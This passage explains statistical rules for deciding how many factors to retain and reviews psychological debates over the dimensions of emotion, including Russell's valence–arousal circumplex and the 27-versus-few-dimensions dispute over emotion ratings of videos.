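Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method in *GENSTRAT*, a study of how well language models play computer-generated betting games with cards. They estimated the strength of 12 models in each of 50 games, then looked for common patterns in the 600 scores. For example, if the strong models pull further ahead in some games than in others, a single factor could describe the pattern. The first factor accounted for 38% of the variance. To measure the effect of noise, the researchers resampled the matches 300 times and kept only the estimation errors. In 95% of the resamples, the first factor of this noise accounted for no more than 33% of the variance, so they kept the real factor.

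For the second factor, they added the noise to a model that already contained one factor, which avoids the overly high thresholds of Horn's method. In the real data, the second factor accounted for 16% of the variance, compared with 18% under this null model, so they dropped it. They also found one factor when they left out the weakest model and when they used only the nine models from the first round of the tournament. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a second, weaker pattern, because 50 games give the test limited power.

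In this example, the threshold also depends heavily on the choice of noise. For 12 models and 50 games, the random-matrix edge is 2.22, about 18% of the total variance of 12. Horn's random numbers would therefore have given a first threshold near 18%, but the real estimation errors gave 33%. One likely reason is that the models played against one another, so an error that raises one model's score lowers the scores of others and creates correlations. A first factor with 25% of the variance would probably have passed Horn's test but failed the one based on estimation errors.

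### Allowing for the factors already found

Several newer rules also use a null model that contains the factors found so far. In the next eigenvalue sufficiency test (NEST), a researcher who has found two factors fits a two-factor model to the data and simulates a thousand or more datasets from it. If the third eigenvalue of the real data exceeds the 95th percentile of the third eigenvalues of the simulated datasets, the researcher adds a factor and repeats the procedure. Otherwise, the researcher keeps two factors.

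*A Comparison of the Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test to Other Stopping Rules* (Caron, 2025) found that NEST still tends to keep too few factors when loadings are weak and samples are small. *Neues zum Faktorenzahlproblem*, a German dissertation, found that NEST was the most accurate method for items with two possible answers, but only with large samples of around 500 people.

The comparison data method, by John Ruscio and Brendan Roche, uses all the eigenvalues together. For each possible number of factors, the researcher builds an artificial population of 10,000 people that has this number of factors and otherwise resembles the real data. The researcher then draws 500 samples from each population and measures how far their eigenvalues are from the real ones. The researcher adds factors until another one no longer improves the match significantly. The method often keeps too few factors when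 loadings are low, but Lim and Jahng found that it can also keep too many in large samples.

Braeken and van Assen's empirical Kaiser criterion needs no simulation. It starts from the upper edge for pure noise and lowers the threshold according to how much variance the earlier components have used up. The threshold for component $j$ is

$$\frac{p - (\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_{j-1})}{p - j + 1}\left(1 + \sqrt{p/n}\right)^2$$

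but never less than one. The fraction is the average variance left for the remaining components. If 100 people answered the six correlated items and the sample eigenvalues happened to equal the true ones, the first threshold would be 1.55, and the first eigenvalue of 3.1 would pass easily. The formula gives 0.90 for the second component, which the rule raises to one, and the eigenvalue of 1.3 passes as well. The third, at 0.4, does not. In the sample of 200 people in which parallel analysis kept one factor, this rule kept all four. But because it never goes below one, it can't detect a factor whose eigenvalue in the sample is less than that, however many people take part.

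### Rules that examine what remains

Other methods check whether the chosen factors leave any shared structure unexplained. Wayne Velicer's minimum average partial procedure, from 1976, removes the principal components one at a time. After each removal, the researcher squares the correlations that remain between items and averages them. The average falls as long as the removed components contain shared variance, and rises once they contain variance specific to individual items. The researcher keeps the number of components at which the average is lowest.

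In the uncorrelated example, the average starts at 0.14, falls to 0.10 after two components and then rises, so the procedure correctly keeps two. If items on different topics correlate at 0.45, the average is 0.07 after one component and 0.10 after two, so the procedure keeps only one. Golino and Epskamp (2017), in *Exploratory graph analysis*, found the same weakness in simulations where two factors correlated at 0.7. The procedure never gave the right answer with five items per factor and at least 500 people, but it almost always did with ten items per factor.

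A different approach is to fit factor models of increasing size and measure how well each predicts the correlations. The sequential chi-square test starts with no factors and adds one at a time until the difference between the model and the data is no longer statistically significant. It tends to keep too many factors. The Hull method weighs each model's fit against its complexity. It discards models that are more complicated than others without fitting better, then looks for an elbow among the rest, where the last factor added improved the fit a lot but another would improve it only slightly. Caron found that this method tends to keep too few factors.

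Golino and Epskamp's exploratory graph analysis estimates the number of factors by counting clusters of items. It connects two items in a network if they still correlate after accounting for all the other items, and a statistical penalty sets weak connections to zero. An algorithm then finds the clusters by taking short random walks through the network, which tend to stay within groups of closely connected items. The clusters also show which items belong together. An early version often split a single factor into several clusters, but the developers later corrected this.

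Counting clusters is reasonable if each item depends mainly on one factor. But items that spread evenly around a circle, as some psychologists believe emotions do, form no clusters, so the number of groups the algorithm finds may be unrelated to the number of factors. Caron cites earlier work in which NEST was accurate for such arrangements and clearly outperformed exploratory graph analysis.

### How often the rules are right

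Researchers test these rules on artificial data with a number of factors they chose. In *How to determine the number of factors to retain*, Auerswald and Moshagen (2019) varied the sample size, the number of items per factor, the loadings and the distribution of answers, and found no rule that was best in all conditions. When there was one factor or the factors were uncorrelated, parallel analysis, the empirical Kaiser criterion and the Hull method did well even in small samples. With correlated factors, the comparison data method and the sequential chi-square test did better, especially when each factor had few items.

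One recommendation is to run the chi-square test together with either parallel analysis, the Hull method or the empirical Kaiser criterion. When the two methods gave the same number of factors, that number was almost always correct. Disagreement suggests that the factors are hard to detect and that the study needs at least 500 people.

Lim and Jahng compared 13 versions of parallel analysis and related methods on 126,000 simulated datasets. The datasets had one, two, four or six factors, four to eight items per factor and between 100 and 900 people. Horn's original method was the most accurate overall. For items with continuous scores, the version that uses the 95th percentile found the right number of factors 94% of the time when there was one factor. With two or more factors, the version that uses the mean did best, but it was right only 65% of the time.

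| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| Two factors | 83% |
| Four factors | 67% |
| Six factors | 46% |
| Loadings from 0.5 to 0.7 | 81% |
| Loadings from 0.3 to 0.5 | 49% |
| Correlations between factors up to 0.3 | 77% |
| Correlations between factors from 0.3 to 0.6 | 54% |

In a large comparison, the most accurate method's overall accuracy fell to 50% when items had only two possible answers and there were two or more factors. These conditions are common in psychology.

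Caron's results are more favourable, partly because the conditions were easier. The study simulated 1,000 datasets for each of 360 scenarios, which had 24 items, between one and eight factors, loadings from 0.4 to 0.8, correlations between factors of at most 0.3, and samples of 120, 240 or 480 people. With one or two factors, parallel analysis, NEST and the empirical Kaiser criterion were right nearly every time. The Hull method and the chi-square test were right only about 80% of the time in these easy cases, so the two studies disagree about the Hull method. With six or eight factors, NEST did best overall and parallel analysis came second.

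Neither did well when loadings were low and samples small, and the random-matrix edge helps explain why. If eight uncorrelated factors have three items each, with loadings of 0.4, the true eigenvalue of each factor is 1.32. In a sample of 120 people, pure noise produces eigenvalues up to about 2.09.

Exploratory graph analysis has its largest advantage when several factors are strongly correlated. Golino and Epskamp simulated 32,000 datasets of items with two possible answers. With two factors, exploratory graph analysis and parallel analysis were about equally accurate, at 96% and 97%. With four factors that correlated at 0.7, exploratory graph analysis found the correct number 71% of the time and parallel analysis 40%.

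*Dimensionality assessment in ordinal data* (2024) tested exploratory graph analysis and parallel analysis under 2,616 conditions on items with four or five ordered answers, such as a scale from "disagree" to "agree". Exploratory graph analysis found the correct number of factors in 71% of cases, and parallel analysis in 54.5%. Nearly all the errors were undercounts. Parallel analysis did better when there was only one factor.

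These averages depend heavily on the conditions researchers include. Exploratory graph analysis does comparatively well in studies with many strongly correlated factors, and most methods look good in studies with few factors and high loadings. Much of this evidence also comes from questionnaires of modest size. *Evaluating Factor Retention in Large Factor Analysis Models* (2026) compares 15 methods on larger models, for which choosing the number of factors is especially difficult.

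### Minor factors and the "true number"

Most simulations assume that a few factors explain every correlation, apart from sampling error. In real questionnaires, two questions may also correlate because they use similar words, for example, or because both mention work. Psychologists call such small shared influences minor factors. Lim and Jahng added them to half of their simulated datasets, and this changed the ranking of the methods. The table shows how often each method was right when items had continuous scores and there were at least two main factors.

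| Method | Without minor factors | With minor factors |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel analysis, mean | 72% | 58% |
| Parallel analysis, 95th percentile | 66% | 60% |
| Parallel analysis with estimated communalities | 78% | 23% |
| Revised parallel analysis | 77% | 21% |
| Comparison data | 67% | 36% |

Parallel analysis with estimated communalities is meant to exclude each item's unique variance before computing the eigenvalues. Revised parallel analysis simulates data from a model with the factors found so far, as NEST does. Both correct known flaws in Horn's method. They outperform it on clean data but do much worse than it when the data contain minor factors.

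This casts doubt on Caron's ranking, because Caron's study included no minor factors. NEST follows nearly the same steps as the revised parallel analysis in the table, so it would probably lose much of its accuracy too. Horn's method holds up better partly because its thresholds are too high, which excludes many minor factors along with some main ones.

When revised parallel analysis erred in these datasets, it usually kept too many factors. These extra factors reflected real influences, because Lim and Jahng had added three minor factors for every main one. Together, the minor factors accounted for about 10% of each item's variance. A dataset scored as having four factors came from a model with 16, so a method that found six had missed ten real influences, but Lim and Jahng counted it as finding two too many. The "true number" is clear in a simulation because the researchers have decided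 which influences count.

With real data, nobody decides in advance how small a factor can be and still be worth keeping. Lim and Jahng point out that a factor model is at best an approximation, even for a whole population. Larger samples make smaller influences detectable, so a sensitive test will keep more factors as the number of people grows. When there were minor factors and loadings were high, revised parallel analysis became less accurate in larger samples. More data reduce sampling error, but they don't determine which factors are worth keeping.

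To make the tests more realistic, Bollmann, Heene and colleagues (2015), in *What can the Real World do for simulation studies?*, ran factor analyses on large real datasets, treated the results as the truth and examined how well different methods recovered them from smaller samples. This keeps much of the messiness of real answers, but the number of factors treated as correct depends on how the researchers counted them in the full dataset. The method can therefore show whether a small sample gives the same count as the full dataset, but not whether either count is right.

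Eigenvalues also leave out most of the information about which items go together. For example, 24 items have 276 correlations but only 24 eigenvalues. Caron notes that infinitely many correlation matrices have the same eigenvalues, and that most of them have no meaningful factor structure. A rule that uses only eigenvalues will still return a number of factors for those matrices.

Lim and Jahng give the example of two models, one with four correlated factors of three items each and one with three uncorrelated factors of four items each. The true fourth eigenvalue is 1.18 in the first model and 0.94 in the second, but in samples of 100 people the values overlap so much that it's almost impossible to tell from them which model produced the data.

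They therefore advise researchers to treat the result of parallel analysis as accurate only to within one factor. If it suggests four factors, researchers should also examine the three- and five-factor solutions and choose the one that makes the most sense. This is sensible but leaves room for wishful thinking, because each solution can be rotated in infinitely many ways and researchers may stop when they find one that matches their theory.

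## Why did emotion research settle on a circle with two axes?

Researchers compare emotion vectors with human ratings of valence and arousal because many psychologists now describe emotion on these two scales. By the 1970s, most psychologists who had factor-analysed people's reports of their moods kept six to twelve independent factors, such as sadness, anxiety and anger. In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, Russell (1980) argued that moods and emotions instead form a circle in a plane, with one axis running from displeasure to pleasure and the other from sleepiness to arousal. Lin and colleagues call this the most influential low-dimensional model of emotion.

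### From the meaning of words to two axes

The axes come from research on the meaning of words in general. The psychologist Charles Osgood asked people to rate words on scales between opposites, such as good and bad, strong and weak, or active and passive. In many languages, three dimensions accounted for much of the variation in these ratings: evaluation, potency and activity. Mehrabian and Russell interpreted the three as emotional responses and called them pleasure, dominance and arousal. They wrote a short questionnaire for each and in 1977 published average ratings for a long list of emotion words.

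The 1977 norms therefore had three dimensions. Russell left dominance out of the circle because it accounted for little variance and, in Russell's view, described the causes or consequences of an emotion rather than the feeling itself. Other studies had also found extra dimensions, but each was small and researchers disagreed about what they meant. Using two dimensions instead of three thus depended partly on what Russell counted as emotion.

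### Russell's 28 words

Russell chose 28 words to represent the whole domain of emotion, including "happy", "excited", "angry", "sad", "sleepy" and "calm". In the first study, 36 students sorted them into eight categories: pleasure, excitement, arousal, distress, misery, depression, sleepiness and contentment. The students then arranged the categories around a circle so that opposite feelings faced each other and similar ones were close together. Ten students produced exactly the order Russell had predicted. Eight items have 2,520 possible circular orders, if we ignore rotation and reflection, so chance can't explain ten matches. Across all the students, the correlation between a student's arrangement and the predicted one ranged from 0.19 to 1, with a median of 0.80.

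Russell next gave each word an angle based on the categories that students had chosen for it, with pleasure at 0° and the other categories at intervals of 45°. "Happy" came out at 8°, "excited" at 49°, "tense" at 93°, "miserable" at 189° and "sleepy" at 272°. This method assumes a circle, although a word would have fallen near the centre if students had sorted it at random.

Russell did not make this assumption in the second study. Another 34 students, none of whom had taken a psychology course, sorted the words into 4, 7, 10 and 13 groups of similar feelings. Russell treated words that students often grouped together as similar and mapped them with multidimensional scaling. The misfit, called stress, fell from 0.288 with one dimension to 0.073 with two, and then only to 0.053 with three and 0.039 with four. The two-dimensional map again looked like a circle. Russell also plotted the words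 directly by their pleasure and arousal ratings. Each of the three maps accounted for 94 or 95% of the variance in the others.

These tasks concern what the words mean. To study feelings, Russell had 343 students rate how accurately each of 518 adjectives described how they had felt so far that day. He then analysed the ratings of the same 28 words, with near-synonyms in place of two of them. The first two principal components formed a rough circle and accounted for 45.8% of the variance. The first two components of Claude's emotion vectors account for a similar share, 41%, though some of the remaining variance in the students' answers is measurement error.

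The plot makes the number of components look clearer than it was. Russell saw an elbow after the second component, but five had eigenvalues above one, so Kaiser's rule would keep five. The empirical Kaiser criterion would also keep five, because the first two components account for so much variance that its threshold falls to the minimum of one. Parallel analysis would probably keep two or three, since the third through fifth eigenvalues average only 1.22.

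After rotation, the five components were happy versus sad, tense versus relaxed, sleepy, angry, and alarmed. "Angry" and "annoyed" made up one component, while "afraid" belonged to another with "alarmed" and "astonished". Russell then ran a second PCA on scores for the five components. Two dimensions accounted for 70.3% of the variance and gave roughly the same circular layout. The five components are therefore correlated, but correlated factors can still be distinct, as worry and boredom were in the six-item example.

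### The case for the circle

The best evidence for the circle is that different tasks produced similar results. In 1952, Harold Schlosberg derived a circle from the mistakes people made when they matched facial expressions to emotions. In later studies, people judged how similar two faces looked, without being given any emotion words, and their judgments also produced two dimensions, one of them pleasantness. Research on voices gave a similar result. *On the relationship between circumplexes* (Yik and Russell, 2004) lists replications of a two-dimensional model in nine languages, including Chinese, Greek, Japanese and Polish.

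Russell also attributed the earlier counts of six to twelve factors to some people's habit of giving high ratings to almost any adjective. This habit weakens the negative correlation between opposites such as "happy" and "sad", so a single scale can look like two independent factors. Studies that changed the rating format tended to find fewer factors, with opposites at the two ends of each.

According to a theory called core affect, the two axes describe a feeling that people always have, made up of some pleasure or displeasure and some degree of arousal. Emotions begin from this feeling. *Do discrete emotions exist?* (Barrett, Gendron and Huang, 2009) describes a version in which the brain combines core affect with sensations from the outside world and learned knowledge about emotions. Someone who feels unpleasantly agitated might therefore experience anger after an insult and fear on a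 dark street.

On this theory, core affect can have two dimensions even if emotions differ in many more ways. Barrett and Russell (1999) wrote in *The Structure of Current Affect* that the number of dimensions "required to describe affect is two". Affect here means the feeling of pleasure and arousal. Their claim is much easier to defend than the claim that two numbers distinguish every emotion.

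### Where to draw the axes

In 1985, David Watson and Auke Tellegen reanalysed published data on mood and arrived at much the same plane. But they emphasised axes at 45 degrees to Russell's. Their Positive Affect runs from sluggish and gloomy to excited, and their Negative Affect from calm to distressed. If $V$ is valence and $A$ is arousal, the new axes are

$$P = \frac{A+V}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad N = \frac{A-V}{\sqrt{2}}$$

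Russell had already pointed out that such a rotation gives a complementary description rather than a contradictory one. *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience* (Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2013) notes that Watson and Tellegen's full model also includes the valence and arousal axes.

The choice still affects what researchers say about emotion. On Russell's axes, pleasure and displeasure are opposites. On Watson and Tellegen's, Positive and Negative Affect are separate scales, which sounds as if good and bad feelings were independent. The apparent conflict comes largely from the names, because both of the rotated scales include arousal. The covariance between them is

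$$\text{Cov}(P,N) = \frac{\text{Var}(A) - \text{Var}(V)}{2}$$

so they are uncorrelated only if valence and arousal vary equally. If the two components of Claude's emotion vectors, with 26 and 15% of the variance, were exactly valence and arousal, the rotated axes would have a correlation of about −0.27.

The textbook chapter *Dimensional Models* explains that Watson and Tellegen wanted their axes to pass through the densest groups of points. This is a common reason for rotating factors, but a perfect circle has no such groups, so if the groups were real, the data did not form a perfect circle.

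Mood ratings alone identify the plane but not which axes in it matter psychologically. Evidence from outside the ratings can also favour one pair of axes. Meyer and Shack (1989) found that Positive Affect shares a dimension with extraversion, while Negative Affect shares one with neuroticism, the tendency to experience unpleasant emotions. A researcher who studies personality may therefore prefer the rotated axes.

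### What makes a circle a circumplex

Researchers have usually judged whether words form a circle by looking at a plot. Acton and Revelle (2004), in *Evaluation of Ten Psychometric Criteria for Circumplex Structure*, set out stricter requirements. The items must correlate with one another, and two dimensions must describe them best. The items must also lie at the same distance from the centre and spread evenly around it, rather than gathering near two axes. Every rotation of the axes then describes them equally well.

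To find out which tests detect these properties, Acton and Revelle simulated 384 datasets with 64 or 128 items and 150 or 600 people. In half of the datasets the items spread around the circle or an ellipse, and in the other half they clustered at the ends of two axes. Five of the ten tests worked. For each test, the table gives the value below which it nearly always gave the right answer after the researchers subtracted each person's average rating.

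| Test | What it measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher Test | Variation in distance from the centre | 0.10 |
| Gap Test | Variance of the angles between neighbouring items | 0.03 |
| Variance Test 2 | Change in the spread of squared loadings on one axis as the axes turn | 0.40 |
| Rotation Test | Change in how closely items follow the axes as the axes turn | 0.14 |
| Minkowski Test | Change in the items' largest loadings as the axes turn | 0.06 |

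The Fisher Test distinguishes a circle from an ellipse, and the other four tests distinguish an even spread from clusters. The Rotation Test, for example, uses the variance of each item's two squared loadings. An item on an axis has squared loadings of 1 and 0, with a variance of 0.5. An item halfway between the axes has squared loadings of 0.5 and 0.5, with a variance of zero. For eight items evenly spaced around a circle, these variances add up to 2 at every rotation of the axes. If all eight items lie on the axes, the total is 4, but it falls to zero when the axes turn by 45 degrees. The test measures this change by dividing the standard deviation of the totals across rotations by their mean.

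Emotion words meet the requirements only approximately. Remington and colleagues (2000), in *Reexamining the circumplex model of affect*, fitted a formal circumplex model to 47 published sets of correlations. The fit was usually acceptable, and opposite feelings usually had strong negative correlations, but the results varied a lot between studies. The researchers also found mixed support for the predicted positions of individual feelings on the circle when they checked ten of the more suitable datasets.

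Russell's own results show similar irregularities. Even spacing would put the 28 words about 13 degrees apart. In the first study, no word fell in the 44 degrees between "sleepy" and "calm", while the next 12 degrees contained six words, from "calm" to "serene". The words also varied in their distance from the centre. In the students' reports of their feelings, this distance is the correlation between a word and the best combination of the pleasure and arousal scales. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.62, and Russell attributed much of their weakness to the unreliability of single ratings.

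All ten tests examine two factors at a time. They can show that items are evenly spread in a plane, but ruling out a third dimension takes separate evidence, because a coiled spring also looks like a circle from one end.

### Which words and which features

Russell's list included "sleepy", "tired" and "droopy", but no words for disgust, shame, guilt, pride or love. The results therefore could not show what distinguishes pride from other pleasant feelings, while the several words for low energy helped arousal stand out. Studies of faces partly avoid this problem because they don't require a list of words. But the researcher still chooses the faces, and an emotion without a distinctive expression is easy to leave out.

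In *The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional*, Fontaine and colleagues (2007) compared emotion words on a broader set of 144 features, which covered how people judge events, changes in the body, expressions, urges to act, feelings and attempts to control emotion. In each of three languages, they needed four dimensions to describe how similar the words were to one another. In order of importance, these were pleasantness, control, arousal and unpredictability.

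Control, which Fontaine and colleagues also call potency, closely resembles the dominance dimension that Russell had left out, and here it ranked above arousal. Russell could reply that many of the 144 features describe the circumstances of an emotion, not the feeling itself. That would defend a two-dimensional account of core affect, but not of the meaning of emotion words, which includes the circumstances. Language models learn from texts full of descriptions of such circumstances, so their emotion vectors may well reflect control and unpredictability too.

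### Meanings or feelings

A person who reads "terrified" in a sorting task probably doesn't feel terror. *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life* (Han and Adolphs, 2024) therefore suggests that studies of single words may measure people's concepts of emotion instead of their feelings. Three of Russell's four analyses have this problem.

Russell replied that the distinction is less sharp than it seems, because people use the same concepts to interpret their own feelings. On this view, a feeling already has a place in the structure by the time a person can report it, which would explain why both kinds of data give a similar circle. But the circles would also be similar if people filled in mood questionnaires according to what the words mean, and Russell's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

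The two kinds of data did differ in the correlation between pleasure and arousal, which was 0.03 across the 28 words but 0.36 in the students' reports of their day. Russell attributed the difference to some combinations of pleasure and arousal being more common than others. The students, for example, had been more delighted than tranquil and more bored than angry. The arrangement of the words can therefore differ from the distribution of people's actual feelings.

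Han and Adolphs provide better evidence about feelings, because they collected ratings of emotions people felt in response to stories and videos and in everyday life. They found dimensions of valence and arousal in all three, so the axes are unlikely to exist only in word meanings. People may still differ in how finely they divide their feelings. Barrett (2004) describes people with high "emotional granularity", who use words such as "sad" and "angry" for distinct experiences, whereas others use them mainly to say they feel bad.

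### Is arousal just intensity?

If strong feelings are always arousing, whether pleasant or unpleasant, the circle collapses into the V that Choi and Weber found in language models. Kuppens and colleagues compared several possible relations in eight datasets. The simplest V has the equation

$$\text{arousal} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 |\text{valence}| + \varepsilon$$

where $\beta_1$ is the steepness of its arms and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. Some kind of V, usually with one arm steeper than the other, fitted best in seven of the eight datasets. Earlier researchers had often missed this because they relied on ordinary correlations.

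However, the V was weak. It explained 34% of the variation in arousal across the average ratings of 956 emotional pictures, but only 6% in people's current feelings and 1% in each of two studies of daily life. The choice of pictures may partly explain the 34%, because the full set contains few calming pictures that are either pleasant or unpleasant. When people rated 16 pictures chosen to cover all combinations of valence and arousal, a slight upward line fitted better than a V.

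The pattern also varied from person to person. Some people mostly felt excited when happy and tense when unhappy, while others tended to feel relaxed when happy and listless when unhappy. The researchers report that the V was steepest in Canada and Spain, flatter in Japan and Korea, and almost flat in Hong Kong. They conclude that arousal can't be reduced to the intensity of pleasure or displeasure, which supports keeping two dimensions.

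*How are you feeling?* (2013) found that when participants rated valence on a single scale from negative to positive, it was largely separate from arousal. But when they rated pleasant and unpleasant feelings on two scales, the sum of the ratings matched their arousal. Likewise, in Watson and Tellegen's rotation, the sum of two scales gives arousal and the difference gives valence. Arousal might therefore be partly a measure of how much a person feels, good and bad together, and whether it looks like a separate dimension may depend on the questionnaire.

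### Anger and fear

Anger and fear lie close together on Russell's circle, and psychologists who believe in discrete emotions consider this a serious failing. They think each basic emotion has its own pattern of feeling, facial expression, bodily change and behaviour, or its own evolved mechanism in the brain. For example, an angry person tends to confront a threat, while a frightened person tends to escape it.

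Barrett and colleagues reply that neither emotion has a single pattern. An angry driver may shout, but someone angry at a colleague may sit still and even smile. A rat in danger may freeze, retreat or kick up its bedding. They also dispute that the amygdala, a small region deep in the brain, is the seat of fear, because it responds to pleasant and unfamiliar things too. In their theory, a state is anger or fear because of how the person interprets it.

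This is a strong argument against a fixed signature for each emotion, but anger and fear could still differ on average. Russell's five-component solution put them on separate components. One of Fontaine and colleagues' four dimensions is a sense of control, which people tend to have more of when angry than when afraid. Barrett and colleagues' theory also distinguishes the two by how the person interprets the situation, not by valence and arousal alone. Defenders of core affect and discrete-emotion theorists can therefore agree that valence and arousal aren't enough to identify an emotion, but still disagree about whether the missing information comes from a dedicated mechanism or from learned concepts.

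## How did emotion ratings yield twenty-seven dimensions in one study and three in another?

Valence and arousal may not be enough to identify an emotion. Two research teams studied how many dimensions are needed, using videos from the same collection, and reached very different answers. Cowen and Keltner (2017) concluded in *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* that people's reports of their feelings have at least 27 dimensions. Han and Adolphs, who used about 1,000 of the same videos, settled on three. Most of the gap comes from how each team decided which dimensions to keep, and some of it from the questions they asked viewers.

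### Twenty-seven dimensions from 2,185 videos

Cowen and Keltner took 34 kinds of emotion, including amusement, awe, horror and nostalgia, from the lists of prominent theorists. They searched websites for material that might evoke each one and collected 2,185 videos, each 1 to 20 seconds long, of subjects such as births, funerals, accidents, practical jokes and pets. The 853 American participants each watched a small selection and reported how it made them feel. Some ticked every word that applied on a list of the 34 emotions, some gave free descriptions, and others rated their feelings from 1 to 9 on 14 scales such as valence, arousal, safety and effort.

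Only about a dozen people ticked words for each video, so chance could easily affect the result for any one of them. Cowen and Keltner therefore looked for patterns on which separate groups of viewers agreed. Cowen (2019), in *Mapping the passions*, a doctoral thesis, outlines the method, called split-half canonical correlation analysis. It works roughly as follows:

1. For each video, divide the people who ticked words into two groups.
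2. In each group, compute the share of people who ticked each word. This gives two tables, $X$ and $Y$, each with 2,185 rows and 34 columns.
3. Find weights $\alpha$ for the columns of $X$ and weights $\beta$ for the columns of $Y$ that make the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible across the videos. In symbols, maximise $\text{Corr}(X\alpha, Y\beta)$.
4. Find further pairs of weights in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
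5. Repeat the analysis with one participant left out each time, and check whether that person's answers follow each pattern. Keep the patterns that hold up consistently.

Cowen explains the last step in more detail for a later study. The researchers scored the omitted person's answers on each pattern and correlated these scores with other people's average scores, after accounting for the earlier patterns. A pattern counted as a dimension if the correlations were consistently positive across omitted people.

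The strongest pattern might be a contrast between pleasant and unpleasant words. A later pattern might have a large weight on "awe" and almost none on the other 33 words. Each counts as one dimension, even if the first accounts for far more of the differences between videos, because a correlation doesn't depend on how much the two quantities vary.

In a second analysis, Cowen and Keltner looked for patterns that the ticked words shared with the free descriptions. They arrived at 27 dimensions, each associated with a different word from the list. They consider this a minimum, since other material might evoke feelings that the videos did not.

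Reported feelings change gradually, for example from anxiety through fear and horror to disgust, or from calmness through aesthetic appreciation to awe, so the videos don't fall into 27 separate groups. Cowen and Keltner also found that the ticked words largely predicted the ratings on the 14 scales, while the scales left much of the variation in the words unexplained. Some of this asymmetry was inevitable, because weighted sums of 14 scales can't reproduce 27 independent dimensions. But it still shows that viewers' choice of words contained information the scales did not capture.

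### Did the categories determine the result?

In a 2018 comment on the study, Barrett and colleagues criticised the method as "confirmatory", meaning that it tests categories chosen in advance. As Lin and colleagues summarise the concern, the method favours testing how well the ratings fit those categories over discovering underlying dimensions. Cowen and Keltner replied that canonical correlation analysis is unsupervised. It is given no information about which emotion a video should evoke, and estimates the number of dimensions from the answers.

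Cowen and Keltner are right on this narrow point. If viewers had used "fear" and "horror" interchangeably, the analysis would have found one dimension for the two words. Later studies by Cowen and others applied closely related methods to other material and showed that the number of dimensions can be far smaller than the number of words.

| Material | Emotion words offered | Dimensions found |
|---|---|---|
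| Videos | 34 | 27 |
| Photographs of faces and bodies | 28 | 28 |
| Short vocal sounds, such as sighs | 30 | 24 |
| Music | 28 | 13 |
| Spoken sentences | 30 | 12 |

The figures for music and speech include only dimensions shared by listeners in two countries, but even within a single country the researchers found just 14.

The broader worry is justified, though. The number of dimensions can't exceed the number of words, and for faces it reached this limit, so a longer list might well have produced a higher count. The choice of videos also matters, because Cowen and Keltner searched for material to match the 34 emotions and then offered viewers the same 34 words. If researchers look for nostalgic videos and put "nostalgia" on the list, they are likely to find a dimension for it. The free descriptions are a useful check because the viewers who wrote them weren't choosing from the list. But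 the second analysis counts only patterns that also appear in the ticked words, so it can't reveal a feeling that the list leaves out.

The answer format also affects the count. If every viewer ticked exactly one word, the shares for each video would add up to one and the videos would lie within a simplex with 34 corners, which spans 33 dimensions. Viewers could tick several words, but someone who ticks "horror" need not say anything about the other 33. Rating scales have the opposite problem. Lin and colleagues warn that requiring people to answer every question may inflate the correlations between emotions. Someone horrified by a video must still rate happiness, safety and fairness, and will probably rate all three low, which makes a single scale from bad to good look more important.

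### Why factor analysis can miss "awe"

According to Cowen and Keltner, their critics recommended the conventional method, counting components with eigenvalues above one. Cowen and Keltner objected that factor analysis ignores how reliably people answer individual items, so it can't show whether people report awe differently from every other emotion.

The common factor model shows why. Whatever the shared factors leave unexplained contains both random error and anything real that is specific to the item, so we can write the model as

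$$x = \Lambda f + s + e$$

where $s$ is the specific part and $e$ is the error. With uncorrelated factors that each have a variance of 1, the covariance matrix of the items within one group of viewers is

$$\Lambda\Lambda^{T} + S + E$$

where $S$ and $E$ are diagonal matrices that hold the variances of the specific parts and the errors. Factor analysis can't separate $S$ from $E$, because both appear only on the diagonal. A second group of viewers makes this possible. The shared factors and specific parts depend on the video, so they are the same for both groups, while the errors are independent. The covariance between the two groups' answers is therefore

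$$\Lambda\Lambda^{T} + S$$

Suppose two groups of viewers agree on which videos inspire awe, but awe is uncorrelated with all the other words. If the variance specific to awe is 1 and the error variance in each group is 0.25, the two groups' answers for awe correlate at 1/1.25, or 0.8. But in either group's correlation matrix, the row for awe is all zeros except for the 1 on the diagonal, which gives an eigenvalue of exactly one. A word that people ticked at random would have the same row and eigenvalue, even though its correlation between the groups would be zero, so no rule based only on this matrix can distinguish the two words.

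Cowen and Keltner are therefore right about the mathematics. But awe may still not deserve its own dimension, because people can agree on when to use a word even if it doesn't name a distinct feeling. For example, viewers might all tick "nostalgia" for grainy old footage just because they recognise the kind of film. Factor analysts usually want several items per factor, partly to guard against quirks like this in a single item.

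Adding near-synonyms to the list can turn a word's specific part into a factor. If the list contained "awe", "wonder" and "reverence", and these words correlated at 0.6 with one another but not with the rest, they would produce an eigenvalue of 2.2. The usual rules would easily detect this factor in a large sample, even though viewers' feelings would be the same as before.

A study that Cowen describes in the thesis is consistent with this. 757 people compared the meanings of 600 English emotion words, choosing the closest match for each word from a list of 25 others. Parallel analysis found 49 candidate dimensions. The participants judged meanings instead of feelings, so the figure isn't directly comparable to 27, but it shows that conventional methods can produce high counts when the word list is long enough.

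### Five dimensions from the same ratings

Azari, Westlin and colleagues, including Barrett, reanalysed Cowen and Keltner's data in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (2020). They first used a topic model, which is designed to find recurring themes in a collection of documents. They treated each video as a document and the words viewers ticked for it as its text. They tried different numbers of topics and measured how well each model fitted the data, but no number below 34 stood out as best. They concluded that the 34 emotions could not be reliably reduced to a smaller set of clusters.

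They then ran PCA on the same ticked words. Parallel analysis kept five components, while other rules kept more, in some cases all of them. Azari and colleagues give the original count as 24 to 26, which apparently refers only to the split-half analysis. The same ratings therefore have five dimensions by one method and about 25 by another.

The mathematics of the awe example explains much of this difference. With 34 words and 2,185 videos, random data produce eigenvalues of up to about 1.27. Parallel analysis therefore tends to reject any component with a smaller eigenvalue, even an emotion that viewers report perfectly reliably, if its eigenvalue is one. The five components it kept must each combine several words. This result is not evidence that the remaining variation is noise.

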